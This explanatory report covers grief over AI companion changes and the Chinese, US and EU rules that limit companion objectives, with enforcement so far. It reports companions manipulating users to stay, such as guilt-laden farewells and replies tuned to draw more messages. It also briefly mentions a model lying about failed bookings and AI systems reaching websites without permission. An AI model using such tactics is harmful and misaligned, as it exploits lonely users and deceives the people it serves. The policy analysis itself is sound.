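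Kirk and colleagues' paper on socioaffective alignment cites reports of heartbreak after a companion's sexual content policy changed, distress during routine maintenance and grief when services closed. After Replika removed erotic role-play, the share of negative posts on its forum nearly tripled. These accounts come from people who chose to speak or post about their loss, so they don't show how common such grief is.

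A companion's memory loss can cause the same grief as a change of objective. Ruan and colleagues describe a New York Times article about a woman in love with ChatGPT. Her companion lost its memories of her every 30,000 words, or about once a week, and each time she grieved and cried with friends as if after a breakup. If people mourn lost memories, a company that changes its companion's objective could reduce the harm by keeping the companion's memories, name and way of speaking.

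Attachment also makes mistakes harder to correct. Safety researchers call a system corrigible if people can modify it or shut it down without it resisting. Users attached to a companion can resist changes to it even if the companion itself never does. The longer a company waits to change a harmful objective, the more attached users the change is likely to hurt, and the more customers the company could lose.

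Every way of making the change causes some harm. Keeping the old version available would spare people a shock, but those most dependent on it would probably be the last to leave. A gradual, unannounced change might be gentler, but users would not know that the companion was pursuing a different goal. Advance notice lets them prepare, and in the British trials 44% of participants chose to say goodbye before the model shut down. However, Ruan and colleagues suggest that expecting a change may itself make dependent users anxious.

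A company could test different lengths of notice by assigning them at random and asking users about their sleep, mood and social life some weeks after the change. It could also tell new users at the start that the companion will change, before they become very attached to it.

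## Laws that restrict what a companion may aim for

China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, forbid companies from making dependence a goal of their companions. Most other laws let the company choose the goal. They restrict particular behaviours, require a notice that the user is talking to AI, or set out what the company must do when a user is in danger.

### What China prohibits

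China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures apply to services for the public in China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and tools for teaching or research are not covered if they do not involve such interaction.

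Under Article 10, a provider may not make it a goal of its service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence, according to the Japanese translation of the full text in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 restricts providers' conduct. They may not cater to users so excessively that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

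Article 10 prohibits the goal itself, even if no user has become dependent. Article 8 applies only if certain results occur, though it is unclear which. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives, whereas Latham & Watkins join them with "and". If both are necessary, Article 8 would not protect a woman who can't sleep without her AI companion but sees her friends as often as before.

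Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. The provider may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.

### Distress, minors and penalties

If a provider notices extreme mood swings in a user, the companion must offer calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must collect their details when the user registers.

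A user who seems dependent must get a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that AI generates the conversation. Everyone must get a reminder about time after each two hours of continuous use. (Latham & Watkins' summary attaches the two-hour reminder to dependent users, but the full text has no such limit.)

Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other human-like service. Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets parents see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending.

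A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. It must send each assessment report to the provincial regulator, and app stores must check that it has done this. Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate heading for emotional dependence. Dependence might appear only indirectly, for instance in figures on how long people use the service.

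Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators begin with a warning and an order to correct the fault. They can also suspend new registrations. In serious cases, or if the company refuses to comply, they can close the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health has been harmed. These fines are small for a company the size of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so the power to close a service matters much more.

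### How Chinese companies responded

The largest companies removed their companions instead of adapting them. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its custom characters on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, announced in early July that theirs would close on 15 July. All three kept their general assistants running. The closures went further than the rules, which allow adults to have companions.

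*ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) attributes the closures to uncertainty, because regulators had not published detailed standards. *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026), a report for Southern Metropolis Daily, quotes Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law. She thinks the companies could not check every character their users had created, so they closed the whole feature to be safe.

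ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification, according to Just Security. Its mode for minors leaves only four characters: three teachers and a homework helper.

*‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. The Measures require advance notice of a closure where possible but set no minimum period. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and let users view their data for another three months.

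Fu also reports that many Chinese people suspect the rules are partly meant to support the government's policy of encouraging births. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, reports that the CAC's stated reasons include harm to minors and danger to users' lives.

### State laws in the United States

New York's companion law, S3008C, took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to remind users that they are talking to a computer, to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and to refer users who show such signs to crisis services.

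California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, the law requires companies to display a notice whenever users might think they are talking to a human. Companies must tell minors that they are talking to AI, and every three hours must remind them of this and suggest a break. They must also have measures against sexually explicit material for minors and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year on how they prevent self-harm.

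Neither law regulates what a companion may be optimised for. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, come closer. Just Security reports that they bar some manipulative tactics, such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. No dedicated US statute gives adults comparable protection, though general consumer law may apply. Mondaq describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs may violate consumer protection and children's privacy laws.

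### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. To show that a companion breaches its ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
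- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others.

The words "or effect" help a regulator who cannot prove what the company intended. The last condition, significant harm, is harder to meet. In the farewell experiments, people who heard that leaving would hurt the companion stayed about 26 seconds longer than those who got a neutral goodbye. Repeated every night for a year, that would take about 2.6 hours of a user's time, which would be unlikely to count as significant harm by itself.

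A regulator would have to argue that the replies did something worse, such as keeping a lonely man from looking for friends, though he might have stayed at home anyway. The month-long trials found no average harm from extra warmth, and the surveys that link companions with poor wellbeing can't show which came first. The Act doesn't require a regulator to wait for an injury, but to meet its "reasonably likely" standard, the regulator would still need evidence of what such replies do to people over months.

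A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A court might decide that severe isolation is such a situation, but the Act doesn't mention loneliness. This ban also requires significant harm, which may build up over time.

### A companion that says it will be lonely

Suppose a man tells his companion that he is going to bed, and it answers, "I'll be so lonely when you leave." The four kinds of rule treat this reply differently.

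| What the rule governs | Example | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | China's ban on making dependence a goal | depends on why the company's system produces it |
| Particular behaviours | Washington's and Oregon's bans on simulated abandonment | banned for minors from 2027, whatever the motive |
| Disclosure | California's and New York's notices | allowed, if the company gives any notice the law requires |
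| Response to a crisis | the duties on suicide in China, California and New York | allowed, but the company must act if the man's messages suggest he is in danger |

China's rule on exits might also apply. It covers users who ask to leave by typing a keyword, and "I'm going to bed" may or may not count as a keyword. If it does, a companion that responds by complaining of loneliness and waiting for an answer is arguably obstructing the exit.

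Disclosure helps least in this case. A 20-minute chat ends long before a two-hour or three-hour reminder, and people who know their companion is artificial can still feel guilty about leaving it. Duball notes in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the EU requires companion and chatbot providers to disclose that their systems are not human from 2 August 2026. The man would not learn from that notice why the companion asks him to stay.

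Rules about crises apply in response to what the user says. If the man replies that nobody else would notice if he died, China's rules require an intervention, and New York's and California's call for a response to suicidal thoughts. Until he says something like that, these rules don't stop his companion from telling him every night that it will be lonely.

### A duty to detect distress

To detect and respond to distress, a company has to analyse what people write at their most private moments. China's rules make the duty to respond subject to users' privacy but do not explain how to balance the two. Zhang told Southern Metropolis Daily that companies have no quantitative standard for when a user's emotions require human intervention, or for what counts as inducing addiction.

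A stricter threshold for flagging users raises fewer false alarms but misses more people in danger. Suppose a companion has a million users, of whom 1,500 are in danger. (The proportion follows OpenAI's estimate of suicidal risk among ChatGPT's weekly users. The error rates below are invented.) A detector that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so nearly nine in ten alarms would be false. A stricter detector that catches half and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would raise only about 100 false alarms but miss 750 people in danger.

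A false alarm inside the chat does little harm, since the user can ignore a suggestion to seek help. A call to an emergency contact can do more. A man may have confided in a companion because he didn't want his parents to know about a problem, and a call to them reveals it whether or not he was in danger. The Chinese rules partly address this by reserving the call for major financial loss and clear danger to life or health.

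They also limit what companies may do with the conversations. Users can copy or delete their chat history, and a provider may not train models on sensitive personal information from chats without separate consent, unless another law allows it. This could prevent a company from using what people confide to train a companion to keep them talking. It could also leave too few realistic examples for training a system to detect distress. Users who delete their history also remove the record that would show whether they are having a bad day or a bad month.

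Privacy law already applies to companions elsewhere. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a Chinese legal analysis, reports that Italy fined the maker of Replika €5 million in April 2025. The company had not clearly identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks. A European company that scanned chats for distress would also need a legal basis for doing so.

### Does the law cover general assistants?

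Most of the surveyed British adults who had used AI for company or support had used a general-purpose system, so a law limited to dedicated companions would not cover that use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said much would depend on whether China's draft covered only companions or virtually all chatbots.

Coverage under the final text depends on whether a service provides ongoing emotional interaction, not on the product's name. The signs listed in the Chinese analysis are a stable personality, a relationship that continues across sessions, emotional support, and the use of closeness to make money. It concludes that a "work assistant" could fall under the rules if it remembers an employee's moods, maintains a relationship and expresses feelings. Zhang makes a similar point about tools that quietly add emotional memory.

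Once the custom characters were gone, the large Chinese companies treated their general assistants as not covered by the rules. But someone can still tell Doubao about a failing marriage every night, and the user and the company may both fail to notice when this becomes ongoing emotional interaction.

California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This criterion concerns a system's abilities rather than its purpose, so an assistant with memory could meet it. The law does, however, exclude customer service bots, video game features and common voice assistants.

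In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) think China's definition needs a list of examples as well as a general description, and that direct and indirect providers should have separate duties. The distinction between providers matters for objectives because a firm that builds a companion on another company's model may write the character but have no control over the reward that trained the model.

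### Proving what a company aimed for

A company is unlikely to write "make users dependent" in a design document, but a measure that sounds neutral could still favour dependence. Chai rewarded replies that drew another message, and XiaoIce's team counted conversation turns. If "service goal" in Article 10 means only what a company says it wants, the ban doesn't cover such measures. If it also means what training and A/B tests select for, a regulator has to show that the measure tracked dependence rather than customer satisfaction.

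Behaviour doesn't reveal a companion's objective either, because a plea not to leave can come from a reward, an A/B test, a character's author or the novels a model learned from. This is a good argument for regulating what companions do instead. An inspector can say goodbye to a companion 200 times and count the replies that try to stop the user leaving, without having to know why they occur. A company can run the same test before launch to check whether it complies.

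Another problem with vague rules is that companies that can't tell whether they comply may withdraw a product that was doing people good, as the Chinese closures suggest. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that some companies warn that rigid rules would impede innovation. Vagueness also gives officials more discretion over whom to punish.

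However, a list of banned behaviours is easy to get around. If legislators ban "I'll be lonely", a system still rewarded for longer conversations may learn to say "Before you go, there's one more thing". Such hints don't mention loneliness, and in the farewell experiments they kept people longest. Williams and colleagues saw a similar shift when a filter blocked their model's lies about failed bookings. A ban on the objective also covers tactics nobody has thought of yet.

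Investigators can also find evidence of a company's objectives in the code that calculates the reward, the records of which version won each A/B test, and the messages in which staff explain the choice. Courts infer a company's purpose from such documents in other areas of law. China's Measures require providers to audit their algorithms and register them with the regulator, and officials can inspect a company on site if it skipped a safety assessment. Whether those officials see the reward code or the A/B results depends on what they ask for.

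The two approaches can support each other, since an audit of farewells can give a regulator grounds to demand the records. A legislature could also ban a specific signal, for example by prohibiting companies from counting messages sent after a goodbye as a success in training or A/B tests. An inspector could check the code for this without proving that anyone intended to make users dependent. The rule would be narrow, though, because a company could still reward total hours of use.

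### Enforcement so far

Chinese regulators have acted mostly on sexual content and the protection of minors. A commentator quoted in Southern Metropolis Daily says that Shanghai's regulator removed 14,000 custom characters in a special campaign. In May, before the Measures took effect, officials in Hangzhou had the companion app EchoMe withdrawn after the newspaper found faults such as a youth mode that users could skip. 彭 (2026), in *AI伴侣乱象调查续*, reports that on 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, which targets AI characters with suggestive output. On the day the Measures took effect, one app still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl.

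App stores can act faster than regulators. Singh (2026), in *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*, reports that Apple removed Talkie worldwide in November 2026, after journalists found that its characters had sent sexual and abusive messages to children. Talkie also had one of the highest rates of manipulative farewells in the audit of six apps, but Apple did not remove it for that reason. None of these actions was based on a finding that a company had aimed to make users dependent.

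The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has questioned companies about their AI companions but not acted against them. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* lists the seven companies in the inquiry the FTC announced on 11 September 2025: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked about safety testing, limits for children, warnings to parents and how the companies make money from the chatbots. The answers about money could show what the companies optimise for. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

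The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency has subpoenaed documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. The incidents behind the investigation mainly involve AI systems that reached websites without permission, not companions that discouraged users from leaving.
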